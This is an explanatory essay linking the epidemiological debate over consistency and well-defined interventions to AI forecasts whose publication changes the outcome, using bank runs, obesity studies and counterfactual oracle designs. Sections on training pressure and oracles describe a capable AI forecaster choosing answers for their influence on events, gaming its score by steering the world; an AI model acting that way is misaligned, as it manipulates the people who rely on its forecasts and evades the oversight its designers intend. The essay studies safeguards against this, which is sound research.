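# What "the forecast is not delivered" means: the well-defined interventions debate applied to AI forecasts

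## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability attached. The classical theory of forecasting assumes that the claim does not affect the event, just as a weather forecast does not affect the weather. Forecasts about people often break this assumption, because people read them and act on them. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have written about the problem since at least the 1920s. It has come up again with AI systems that forecast, and some designers hope to avoid it by asking the system how likely the event would be if nobody received the forecast. Epidemiologists have long disputed whether a question of that form has an answer before someone specifies how the hypothetical change comes about.

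### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates it with an invented bank that is sound until a rumour of insolvency spreads. Enough depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money that the bank fails. In Merton's definition, the prophecy starts out false, and the behaviour it provokes makes it true. The prophet can then cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. A footnote covers the opposite case, a prophecy that fails because it changes what people do from what they would have done "had the prophecy not been made". Later authors call such forecasts self-defeating.

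The effect of a forecast is harder to determine in a real bank run. On 26 June 2008 the US senator Charles Schumer released a letter to regulators about IndyMac, a bank in Pasadena, California. The letter, as quoted in Time's timeline of the panic, *IndyMac*, warned that the bank "could face a failure if prescriptive measures are not taken quickly". Over the next eleven business days depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion, and on 11 July the federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, closed the bank. According to the agency's *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008), the run was the immediate cause of the closure, and the letter took away time that the bank needed to find new capital or a buyer. The agency's director also conceded that the bank was "already in distress". Schumer replied that the letter held "no new revelations" and that the bank's problems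 had been building for years, the Sun Journal (2008) reported.

Both sides accept that the letter was sent and that depositors withdrew their money. They disagree about what would have happened to IndyMac that July without the letter, which nobody observed. Merton's bank was fictional, so he could stipulate what would have happened to it.

Experiments offer more control. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports online studies with 1,305 people. Participants could take one box, which held either $3 or nothing, or take it together with a second box that always held $1. The researchers told them that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that the first box held money only if the system expected them to take it alone. In fact, no system was predicting anything. In one of the studies, 201 people played five rounds, and the supposed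 AI made the same prediction every time, "one box" for some players and "both" for the others. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although the prediction policy never changed. Part of the rise occurs because a standing prediction of "both" leaves the first box empty in every round, which gives a player who notices this good reason to take both boxes for the sure dollar, but this is still a way for a forecast to make itself true.

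Self-defeating forecasts are often useful. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that estimate which patients are likely to return soon after discharge. A high estimate prompts follow-up care, and if the care works, the patient stays at home and the estimate looks wrong. The paper's opposite example is a model that predicts death. Doctors who trust a high estimate may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

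These examples treat a forecast as either true or false. For a forecast that gives a probability, a better fit is the definition in *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, under which a public forecast fulfils itself when it alters behaviour in ways that make the forecast event more probable. This still involves a comparison with an unmade forecast, since "more probable" means more probable than the event would have been without the public forecast.

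### Accurate about which world?

People normally check a forecast by waiting to see what happens. When the forecast itself affects what happens, it could be accurate about the world in which people read it or the world in which they do not. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, distinguish public predictions from private ones, such as a prediction hidden in a desk drawer. A prediction that would be right if kept private can be wrong once it is public.

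A forecaster who tries to predict what will happen once people have read the forecast may have no correct answer to give. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast correct when it equals the distribution of outcomes that issuing it brings about. They describe a stylised epidemic in which no forecast is correct. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Cases are certain to be few with distancing and many without it. The true chance of many cases is therefore 0% after a forecast above 50% and 100% after any other forecast, so no forecast matches the chance that results from issuing it.

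In other situations, more than one forecast would be accurate if published. For example, publishing a low probability of a bank run may calm depositors and make a run unlikely, while publishing a high one may frighten them and make a run likely. A forecaster who chooses between these numbers is therefore also choosing how likely a run is.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that under certain conditions there are forecasts that remain accurate once published. Perdomo adds that a forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that agree with outcomes on average, however the audience reacts. In the stylised epidemic, the forecaster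 could toss a coin each time to choose between announcing 50% and 51%. Many cases would follow half the time, so the average forecast and the average outcome would differ by half a percentage point. But the announcements would be nearly worthless as information. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can agree with outcomes in this sense and explain none of the variation in them.

Accuracy among readers also doesn't show that a forecast did any good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that has to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients and keeps it for those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model distinguishes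 patients who live longer from those who die sooner at least as well as before.

Machine-learning researchers study these problems under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and others. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something, as "I apologize" does. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data keep the same statistical pattern after a model is deployed, but deployment can change that pattern. For example, when a navigation system recommends the fastest road after a concert, many drivers take it and the road jams. Performative prediction therefore replaces the fixed pattern with a function, the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after a model with parameters θ is deployed. Researchers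 look for models that are either performatively stable or performatively optimal. A stable model is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining does not change it. An optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce. The concern now extends to systems that retrain on records their own earlier forecasts helped to shape, and *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (2026) calls for benchmarks that take this into account.

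### Why ask about the world without the forecast

Stability and optimality both concern a world in which some model is in use. A designer may prefer to predict what would happen if the forecast had no effect. One reason is that the no-match and many-match problems then disappear, because the target no longer depends on the forecast. Another is that such a forecast gives information about the bank or the epidemic itself, apart from the public's reaction to a number.

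The other reason concerns training. If developers deploy a system's forecasts, wait for the outcomes, and keep the versions that scored best, they will favour versions that issue self-fulfilling forecasts, because those score well, whether or not anyone wanted that. A weak system selected this way becomes a biased forecaster, but the fear is that a very capable one would come to choose its answers for their influence on events. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues warn in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that selecting on errors measured after deployment would create pressure to steer the world. Their main remedy is to train on a fixed body of data and never on the consequences of the system's own answers. An earlier paper on the same design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), contains the hypothetical question itself, in which the user asks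 for the probability of an event on the assumption that the AI's output has no influence on reality.

Boeken and colleagues instead recommend conditional forecasts, one for each possible response, such as expected cases if the government imposes distancing and expected cases if it does not. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and nothing else affects both the response and the outcome, these conditional numbers do not change with what the forecaster announces. This works well when a few officials choose from a short list of measures, but it is little help with a bank run, because the public responds to the forecast by withdrawing money, which is the event being forecast.

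### Potential outcomes

Statisticians have a notation for comparing what happens with what would have happened. A potential outcome is the outcome that a unit, such as a patient or a bank in a given month, would have if a treatment took a stated value. Here the treatment is what becomes of the forecast. A forecast is delivered when its intended readers receive it, and withheld when they do not, by whatever means. Let Y be 1 if the bank suffers a run within the month and 0 if it does not. Then Y(delivered) is the outcome with delivery, Y(withheld) is the outcome without it, and the effect of delivery on this bank in this month is their difference:

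Y(delivered) − Y(withheld)

Four combinations are possible.

| Y(delivered) | Y(withheld) | Effect of delivery | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | The forecast brings on a run |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | The forecast prevents a run |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A run happens either way |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No run happens either way |

Merton's bank belongs in the first row. If Schumer's letter counts as a forecast, the dispute over IndyMac is about whether it belongs in the first row or the third.

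The record of events cannot decide it, because for any one unit only one of the two potential outcomes ever comes to light. The statistician Paul Holland made this point in 1986, and it recurs in current work on prediction such as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026). With D = 1 for delivery and D = 0 for withholding, the observed outcome is

Y = Y(delivered) · D + Y(withheld) · (1 − D)

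Zezulka and Genin use an equation of this form, but their D is a decision about a person, such as hospital admission. Applying it to the delivery of the forecast goes beyond their paper. The equation also depends on consistency, the condition at the centre of the epidemiologists' dispute.

Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, objects that nobody can verify what would have happened had a forecast stayed private, and instead proposes comparing a theory's record before and after people come to believe it, both of which we can observe. For example, an economist's theory might predict wheat prices correctly until growers believe it, plant less and so push the price above the prediction. This comparison is a sensible test for a theory that yields many predictions in a fairly steady world, but it can't show how a forecast affected one bank in one month. The objection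 also leaves open whether Y(withheld) has a definite value, since a quantity may have one even if nobody can observe it.

### The bank example

The following case is invented, and so are all its figures. A bank supervisor now and then asks an AI system how likely a named bank is to suffer a run within a month, and publishes the answer. Most months pass without a forecast, so depositors have no particular reason to expect one. This month the supervisor has asked about one bank. If the supervisor publishes the forecast, the chance of a run is 10%:

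Pr[Y(delivered) = 1] = 0.10

That figure already includes the effect of publication on depositors, whether it frightens or reassures them. To learn how publication changes the risk of a run, the supervisor also needs Pr[Y(withheld) = 1], the probability of a run if the forecast is withheld. Publishing makes a run more likely if that probability is below 10% and less likely if it is above 10%. Past months without a forecast are a poor guide to this probability, since a supervisor probably asks about a bank when there is already cause for concern.

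The first figure has a fairly clear meaning because the supervisor has a usual way of publishing. But the supervisor could withhold the forecast in more than one way. Staff might delete the answer before anyone reads it, or the supervisor might announce that no forecast will appear this month, and depositors could well react to the announcement. There may therefore be no single number for the chance of a run if the supervisor withholds the forecast.

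## The consistency assumption and the obesity dispute

The epidemiologists' dispute has mostly been about body weight. Many studies report that obese people die earlier than thinner people. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected that the question behind these studies is unclear because they don't specify how anyone's weight would change. The objection rests on a condition that statisticians call consistency. Researchers still disagree about whether consistency is an assumption that can fail or a logical truth.

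### What consistency requires

Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a widely used textbook, illustrate potential outcomes with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Let A be 1 for patients who receive a transplant and 0 for those who do not, and let Y be 1 for patients who die within five days. Zeus has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the transplant and Y(0) without it. Since Zeus did have the transplant and did die, it seems safe to conclude that Y(1) = 1. Consistency is the general rule behind that conclusion:

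if A = a, then Y = Y(a)

If a person received treatment a, their observed outcome is the outcome they would have if the treatment were set to a.

Researchers rely on the rule whenever they estimate a causal effect, even in a randomised trial. They want to know Pr[Y(1) = 1], the share of all patients who would die if everyone had a transplant. They observe Pr[Y = 1 | A = 1], the share of deaths among the patients who had one. Two equalities connect these quantities:

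Pr[Y(1) = 1] = Pr[Y(1) = 1 | A = 1] = Pr[Y = 1 | A = 1]

Random allocation justifies the left equality because it makes the patients who receive transplants a fair sample of all the patients. Consistency justifies the right equality, which replaces the potential outcome with the recorded outcome.

Randomisation does not guarantee the equality on the right. Hernán and Robins describe two trials of a surgical operation with identical populations and the same written protocol, which does not state which surgeon should operate on which patient. In one trial the experienced surgeons take the high-risk patients, and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients go to surgeons without regard to risk or experience, and the death rate is much higher. Both trials allocated patients at random, but their results differ because the protocol's word "operation" covered two different ways of matching surgeons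 to patients.

Hernán and Robins therefore split consistency into two requirements. First, researchers must specify what a stands for precisely enough to give the potential outcome Y(a) a single value. Second, that potential outcome must be linked to the data, so at least some people in the records must have received the specified treatment.

Even when Y(a) is well defined, the link between it and the recorded outcomes can fail. Suppose researchers specify that a transplant includes a surgeon who has done at least ten of them in the past five years, but every surgeon in their records has done between five and nine. Nobody in the data received that treatment, so no recorded outcome equals Y(1). The researchers can proceed only if they assume that experience beyond the fifth transplant makes no difference. Records of patients whose surgeons had done at least ten would remove this problem. More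 records would not help if Y(a) had no definite value, because there would be nothing to estimate.

### Versions of treatment

When Y(a) lacks a single value, the usual reason is that the label a covers several different things. The statistician Donald Rubin excluded this possibility with his stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA, which has two parts. "No interference" means that one person's outcome does not depend on the treatment other people receive. It would fail for Zeus if news of another patient's transplant upset him so much that he did not survive his own. "No hidden versions" means that no treatment comes in different forms that would give the same person different outcomes. According to *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011), Rubin credited this second part to Jerzy Neyman, who wrote about it in 1935.

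Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, illustrate hidden versions with an imaginary trial of cycling. The researchers randomly assign people to ride 30 miles a week or not to ride, and check who loses at least five pounds. Without the researchers' knowledge, some of the rides are on a hilly stretch of the path and others on a flat one. Some people would lose the weight only on the flat stretch, where they ride faster, and some only on the hilly one, where the climbing is hard work. For a person who loses the weight only on the flat stretch, the outcome of "riding 30 miles a week" is 1 (loses the weight) there and 0 on the hills. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that nobody can state the effect of cycling on such a person without specifying the terrain.

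To keep track of versions, VanderWeele and Hernan write Y(a, k) for the outcome a person would have if treatment A were set to a by means k. For an operation that any of three surgeons might perform, k is 1, 2 or 3, and each patient has three potential outcomes under surgery instead of one. In 2009 VanderWeele gave the name treatment-variation irrelevance to the condition that the means make no difference:

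Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every person and for any two versions k and k′ of treatment a

If Y(a, k) is the same for every version k of treatment a, researchers can drop k and write Y(a). If it differs between versions, Y(a, k) may still have a definite value for each version, but Y(a) does not. VanderWeele and Hernan restate consistency for this case as the condition that a person who received version k of treatment a shows the outcome Y(a, k). In this form, consistency can hold even when the versions differ in their effects. Researchers can also average over the versions, but the average is a different quantity with its own difficulties.

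Treatment-variation irrelevance does not guarantee consistency either. Suppose that each patient assigned to surgery in a trial would have the same outcome whichever of the three surgeons operated, but that patients who choose surgery themselves recover better because they believe in it. The volunteers' outcomes then differ from those they would have had if they had been assigned to surgery. One could reply that choosing surgery and being assigned to it are two versions of the treatment, and many authors do combine treatment-variation irrelevance and consistency into one condition. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, a methods paper, includes in its definition of consistency the requirement that "all realistic ways of delivering a treatment are equivalent" in their effect on patients.

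*Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented golf hole to show how versions of a treatment can mislead. Among players who use a putter for their second shot, 10% finish the hole in two strokes or fewer, against 1% of those who use an iron. Golfers mostly putt when their first shot has reached the green, so the position of the ball is a version of the treatment "putting". Ordering a player to putt from the long grass would hardly produce the same scores. Knaeble and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, differences in skill cannot explain the whole gap, but skill and ball position together plausibly can. The researcher still has to judge from knowledge of golf how much the position matters, since the scorecards do not record it.

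Irrelevance is easier to satisfy if outcomes are partly a matter of chance. Lundberg (2019), in a set of teaching slides called *Versions of Treatment*, points out that the versions then need only give each person the same probability of the outcome. A patient might have a 5% risk of death under any of the surgeons, even though the actual outcome could differ from one surgeon to another. The epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman told a 2026 conference on causal inference that SUTVA is "mostly not necessary" for valid causal estimates. The blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026) describes the second half of SUTVA as the claim that potential outcomes are deterministic, and agrees with Spiegelman that real outcomes are random. This is a fair objection to determinism, but hidden versions are still a problem when outcomes are random. If hills give a cyclist a 60% chance of losing five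 pounds and flat ground gives the same cyclist 20%, "the chance if this person cycles" is ambiguous.

### Does obesity shorten life?

Doctors commonly measure obesity by body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. By the traditional definition, a person with a BMI of 30 or more is obese. A man 1.80 metres tall has a BMI of 30 at about 97 kilograms and a BMI of 20 at about 65.

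Hernán and Taubman interpret the claim that obesity shortens life to mean that a group of people would have a higher risk of death over some period if they had a BMI of 30 than if they had a BMI of 20. The claim compares two potential outcomes for each person, Y(30) and Y(20), at most one of which corresponds to that person's actual BMI. A study that compares heavy people with thin people must use the thin people's outcomes in place of the heavy people's Y(20).

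The next premise is that nobody can set BMI directly. A doctor can give a patient a pill, but can change the patient's BMI only through something else, such as diet, exercise, liposuction or smoking, which tends to keep people thin. Hernán and Robins contrast the effect of weight itself with the effect of a weight-loss pill, which a person can take without any further decision about diet or exercise.

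These means also affect the risk of death in ways that have little to do with weight. Exercise strengthens the heart even in people who lose no weight. Smoking causes cancer and heart disease. Liposuction carries the risks of an operation and leaves the patient's habits as they were. So the same man could die at different ages depending on how he reached 65 kilograms. Hernán and Taubman write in their abstract that "different methods to modify BMI may lead to different counterfactual mortality outcomes". Pearl (2018) quotes the abstract at length in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, an article that borrows their title to dispute them. Hernán and Robins give an example involving weight gain. In one universe, Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40 because he exercises less, and has a fatal heart attack at 49. In a parallel universe, he gains the same weight in the same years by eating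 more, and has no fatal heart attack before 50. "Zeus's outcome after gaining 20 kilograms" therefore depends on how he gained them.

The last premise is that observational studies of obesity record what people weigh but not how they came to weigh it. Someone with a BMI of 20 may be a runner, a heavy smoker or a person with an undiagnosed illness. Hernán and Taubman, quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, infer that the outcome "when assigned to a BMI of 20 is too vague a concept". Because a comparison that includes a vague quantity is itself vague, they conclude that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill-defined. On a Harvard web page about this work, Hernán includes the effect of obesity on mortality among the questions that "aren't good scientific questions".

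The argument combines a complaint about data with one about meaning. The first is that studies fail to record how people became thin, which better questionnaires could fix. The second would remain even if researchers knew everything about each person's diet, exercise and smoking. They could then estimate what would happen if obese people took up running or ate less. Hernán and Robins accept such estimates, but say they describe the effects of running and eating less rather than the effect of obesity. On this view there is nothing further for "the effect of obesity" to refer to, and critics reject this part of the argument.

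The premise that the means have different effects is hard to dispute for smoking and running, but less obvious for two sensible diets that bring a person to the same weight. Hernán and Taubman write only that the methods "may" lead to different outcomes, and how much they differ is a question for medical research. If the outcomes differed only slightly, the vagueness would do little harm. Hernán and Robins allow that researchers studying the effect of lowering blood pressure with drugs may be willing to assume that the choice of drug does not matter.

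Whether it matters how someone became obese also depends on the outcome. Hernán and Robins consider the effect of obesity on job discrimination, measured by whether an employer who has seen an applicant's CV and photograph offers an interview. The employer responds to how the applicant looks, and the photograph does not show whether lack of exercise or a rich diet caused the obesity. Treatment-variation irrelevance is therefore plausible for this outcome, though not for death.

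Much of public health depends on how this dispute is resolved, because officials and journalists routinely count the deaths and costs that obesity causes. Pearl cites a 2012 Reuters report that projected an extra $66 billion a year in obesity-related medical costs in the United States by 2030, and observes that on Hernán and Taubman's reasoning the notion of such costs is undefined. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that the same reasoning would make a claim that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year undefined too, and counts this as a reason to reject the reasoning.

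### Does water kill?

Hernán's 2016 paper *Does water kill?* returns to the subject, using the London cholera epidemic of 1854, in which the physician John Snow traced deaths to drinking water. In that case the answer to "Does drinking water kill?" seems to be yes, but the question can't be answered in general, since people also die without water. Lundberg's slides follow Hernán as he makes the question more exact, one phrase at a time. The right-hand column below gives a reason each phrase might matter.

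| Phrase that Hernán adds | What it settles |
|---|---|
| "fresh" water | Sea water is dangerous in itself |
| "a swig of" | A mouthful and ten litres have different effects |
| "from the Broad Street pump" | Only some sources carried the disease |
| "between August 31 and September 10" | The same pump was not equally dangerous all year |
| "compared with drinking all your water from other pumps" | The alternative could also be drinking nothing, which is fatal |
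| "and not initiating a rehydration treatment if diarrhea starts" | Replacing lost fluids prevents many cholera deaths |

Hernán advises refining the question "until no meaningful vagueness remains". The resulting question is still not perfectly exact, since it does not state the time of day or the size of the cup. Hernán and Robins similarly argue that a study of exercise need not record whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise around the park, because experts agree that the direction does not affect health. They admit that the experts could be wrong, and people can dispute how much detail is enough.

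The phrase about other pumps describes what untreated people do instead, a detail the original question left out. "Not drinking from the Broad Street pump" covers everyone who drank from another pump, drank only beer or drank nothing. Descriptions that begin with "not" are often this broad. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues, 2019), a statistics tutorial, gives an example from research on breastfeeding. If the treatment is breastfeeding for three full months, the untreated group includes mothers who never started and mothers who stopped a few days short of three months.

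Lundberg's slides also present the opposing view, to provoke discussion and not necessarily because Lundberg holds it. On this view, a researcher could draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and include the date, the trip to the pump and the rehydration therapy as separate variables. The graph would then contain each detail that Hernán adds to the wording of the question. A question would be vague only if its graph were too imprecise, and such a graph would be wrong.

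### Definition, axiom, assumption or theorem

Hernán and Robins imagine a reader who asks whether, if a person takes aspirin and dies, death is by definition that person's outcome under aspirin. If so, no study could violate consistency. The subtitle of Judea Pearl's 2010 reply to the epidemiologists, *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, lists four things consistency could be: an axiom, a definition, an assumption or a theorem.

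If consistency is a definition, it is part of what "the outcome under aspirin" means. If it is an axiom, it is a basic rule for reasoning about potential outcomes, accepted without proof. If it is an assumption, it is a statement about a particular treatment in a particular study, and it may be false. Stephen Cole and Constantine Frangakis, and separately VanderWeele, took the view in 2009 that it is an assumption. According to Pearl's summary, they held that consistency rules out side effects of the treatment on the outcome, and they developed extra notation to make this explicit.

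Pearl, a computer scientist, answered that consistency is a theorem. The proof is short if one starts, as Pearl does, from a structural model, which is a set of equations that state how each variable depends on others. In a simplified version for obesity, let death Y depend on a person's BMI X, on whether the person smokes, S, and on everything else about the person, U:

Y = f(X, S, U)

The potential outcome Y(x) is what this equation yields if we replace X by the value x and leave S and U alone:

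Y(x) = f(x, S, U)

For a person whose actual BMI is x, the two right-hand sides are identical, so Y = Y(x). This is consistency, and it holds regardless of smoking or its side effects. Pearl notes that philosophers who define counterfactuals by possible worlds reach the same result. They take "the outcome if this person had been treated" to be the outcome in the possible world most like ours in which the person is treated, which is our own world if the person was in fact treated.

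The harm from smoking can also be treated as confounding. Smoking affects both weight and death, so a comparison of thin people with heavy people mixes its effects with those of weight. Researchers deal with this by comparing smokers with smokers. Lundberg's slides suggest treating Hernán's example, in which weight depends on smoking or moderate exercise, the same way. If we label smoking and exercise as confounding variables, it is no longer clear that consistency is a separate assumption.

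Pearl (2018) also explains why Rubin needed an assumption where a theorem was available. In Rubin's writings, the x in Y(x) is always a treatment that somebody assigns, never simply a state such as a temperature or a weight. If we don't distinguish the state from the instrument that produces it, any side effect of the instrument looks like part of the state's effect, and we have to assume it away.

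The theorem is correct, but it covers only people who in fact have the BMI in question. For an obese man, it establishes that Y(obese) is the outcome he had, but not what his outcome would have been if he had not been obese, which is the half of the comparison that Hernán and Taubman call vague. Hernán and Robins accept that consistency always holds under the philosophers' definition, but reply that the "closest possible world" is always somewhat vague when the treatment differs from the actual one.

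Pearl's structural model does supply a value for the other half, since one can put any number for X into the equation. But the accuracy of this value depends on the equation. If fat around the organs is more dangerous than fat under the skin, two people who are alike in every other way could have the same BMI and different risks, and no single function of BMI would be right for both. Pearl grants that BMI is a coarse stand-in for obesity and that several bodily measurements would be better. A researcher who doubts that the effect of BMI is well defined can therefore restate this in Pearl's terms as a doubt about whether the model is correct. In *Versions of Treatment*, Lundberg similarly writes on one slide that a correct graph implies a well-defined effect.

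Whether consistency is an assumption or a theorem affects what researchers should do. If it is an assumption, they have to name a way of changing weight before they estimate anything, and their question is defective if they don't. If it is a theorem, the question is sound even if they name none, but they have to build a model that includes everything that influences both weight and death. In practice, both approaches often need the same data, including who smokes, who exercises and who is ill.

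The approaches treat the case of a thin smoker differently. Suppose a man smokes heavily and has a BMI of 20, and we ask whether he would be more likely to die within ten years if his BMI were 30. In the equation above, he goes on smoking and only his weight changes. Hernán and Taubman would ask how he gained the weight. Many smokers gain weight when they quit, and quitting might lengthen his life. Overeating while still smoking probably would not. Pearl answers that the effect of the weight itself needs no reference to any of these histories. That claim needs its own justification, because the proof of consistency does not establish it.

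Applied researchers mostly still treat consistency as an assumption that can fail. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* lists it among the conditions for a valid estimate, and Knaeble and colleagues give a way to calculate how much its failure could bias a result. Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues (2025), in *Inconsistent consistency*, evaluate the demand for well-defined interventions in applied epidemiology, so the question Hernán and Taubman raised in 2008 is still debated.

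### "Not obese" and "not delivered"

These authors write about health, golf and drinking water, and the application to forecasts goes beyond them. But nothing in Hernán and Taubman's argument depends on the subject being the human body. "Not delivered" stands to the bank run as "not obese" stands to death:

| | Obesity | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome Y | Death | A run on the bank within the month |
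| Treatment | Obese or not obese | Delivered or not delivered |
| Some versions k of the "not" | Diet, exercise, liposuction, smoking | Staff delete the answer unread; the supervisor announces that no forecast will appear |
| Effect of a version by another route | Smoking causes cancer | The announcement alarms depositors |
| Potential outcome for a given version | Y(not obese, k) | Y(withheld, k) |

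Whether Pr[Y(withheld) = 1] is a single number therefore depends on treatment-variation irrelevance. If every way of withholding the forecast leads to the same chance of a run, the condition holds in its probabilistic form, and the question "how likely is a run if the forecast is not delivered?" is clear enough. Calling consistency a theorem does not settle whether every way does. In a month when the supervisor publishes the forecast, consistency equates the bank's outcome with Y(delivered) but does not determine Y(withheld).

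## Ways of withholding a forecast

Proposals for safer AI predictors often describe a withheld forecast only as one that nobody reads, without explaining how it is withheld. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a counterfactual oracle as one that earns its reward in the world "where no one reads the answer". That phrase doesn't specify why nobody reads the answer or what people see instead.

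*Causal Inference with Two Versions of Treatment* (2017) addresses the same problem in studies where researchers can see two types of untreated subjects but are unsure whether the difference matters. The table below extends that idea to the supervisor's forecast for the bank, which the paper does not cover. It assumes that the supervisor normally removes each forecast from the website when the month it covers ends, so the bank's page is empty in most months.

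| Way of withholding | Does the supervisor ask the system? | What depositors see during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested | No | An empty page |
| Silent erasure | Yes, but staff delete the answer unread | An empty page |
| Announced silence | Either | A notice that no forecast will appear this time |
| Old figure left on display | Either | An earlier forecast for the same bank |
| Fixed default shown instead | Either | A figure or message that the supervisor chose beforehand |
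| Delay | Yes | An empty page until some later date, then the forecast |
| Delivery to some readers only | Yes | The forecast for some readers, an empty page for the rest |
| Programme never existed | No, and it never has | No page, this month or earlier |

### Never requested and silently erased

If the supervisor does not ask about the bank this month, the system does no work on it and no forecast exists. The rest of the programme continues, including forecasts for other banks.

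Silent erasure adds a request, a computation and an answer that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built an oracle design around it. Most of the time people read the oracle's answer, and the oracle earns nothing. Occasionally, at random, an erasure occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Let I be 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, let F be the quantity in question, and let o be the answer. The reward is

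R = I · S(F, o)

where S is a scoring rule under which the best answer is the expected value of F. Only erased answers earn anything, so the oracle does best by reporting E(F | erasure), the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing from an answer that would change what readers do.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Company number i earns 26 − i if nobody sees the prediction. If people see it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones, as the design intends. The simulation has only one way of withholding a prediction, so each company has only one possible profit when its prediction is withheld.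 A real company or bank may earn different amounts depending on how the prediction is withheld.

### Something in the forecast's place

With announced silence, readers learn that a forecast could have appeared but did not. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the system returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of a probability when it estimates that releasing the probability would add too much risk of harm. The person who asked then knows that the system withheld its answer, so this design is closer to announced silence than to silent erasure.

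A supervisor can show a fixed default whatever the system answers, such as the long-run average for all banks or a standard message. Unlike an old figure left on display, a fixed default was never a real forecast for this bank. A default can also be an action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives two examples of an output without influence on reality, one where the output is "immediately deleted" and one where "a predefined mitigating action is taken". If that action were an emergency loan to the bank, depositors would have much less reason to run than if the output were only deleted.

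### Late, or only for some

The British mini-budget of September 2022 combined several ways of withholding a forecast. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster of the UK's public finances, sent a draft forecast to the new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, on 6 September and offered to update it to cover his policies. The government did not commission the update, The Independent reported, and on 23 September Kwarteng announced the mini-budget, which included £45 billion of tax cuts, without a forecast. Kwarteng had therefore read a draft that the public had not seen, and the updated forecast did not exist. According to City AM's *OBR financial report and government fiscal plan*, Kwarteng later said that publishing the draft would not have been appropriate because it did not capture the new policies. The OBR's chair released the September note describing the draft only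 after a decision by the Information Commissioner, ten months after the note was written (Hughes 2023, *FOI Information on preparatory work for the mini budget*).

A delay of a day and a delay of ten months are different treatments. VanderWeele suggested in 2009 that different starting times could count as versions of a treatment, as Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) note in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, and publication dates fit that suggestion well. In the bank example, a forecast that appears a week late still leaves depositors about three weeks to react, but one that appears after the month ends cannot affect a run in that month.

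The effect of delivering the forecast to only some readers also depends on who they are. If the supervisor sends it to the bank's managers, they may raise cash and make a run less likely. If a few large depositors receive it instead, they may withdraw their money, and other depositors may notice.

### A world without the programme

If the forecasting programme had never existed, earlier months would differ as well as the present one. Depositors would never have seen an official forecast for any bank, and the supervisor would never have acted on one. Whether anyone could bring about such a world is a separate question.

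*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers how to get safe answers from systems that predict text or events, describes several worlds of this kind. In one, nobody sees the system's predictions. In another, people have promised to ignore the prediction if a random number generator gives a certain result, and it does. A third contains no powerful AI systems at all. The paper favours the third, because in the others a different AI system could predict what the ignored system would have said, and people might act on that prediction. It also warns that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a system that has to assume they did may infer that something has gone badly wrong in that world and base its forecast on that.

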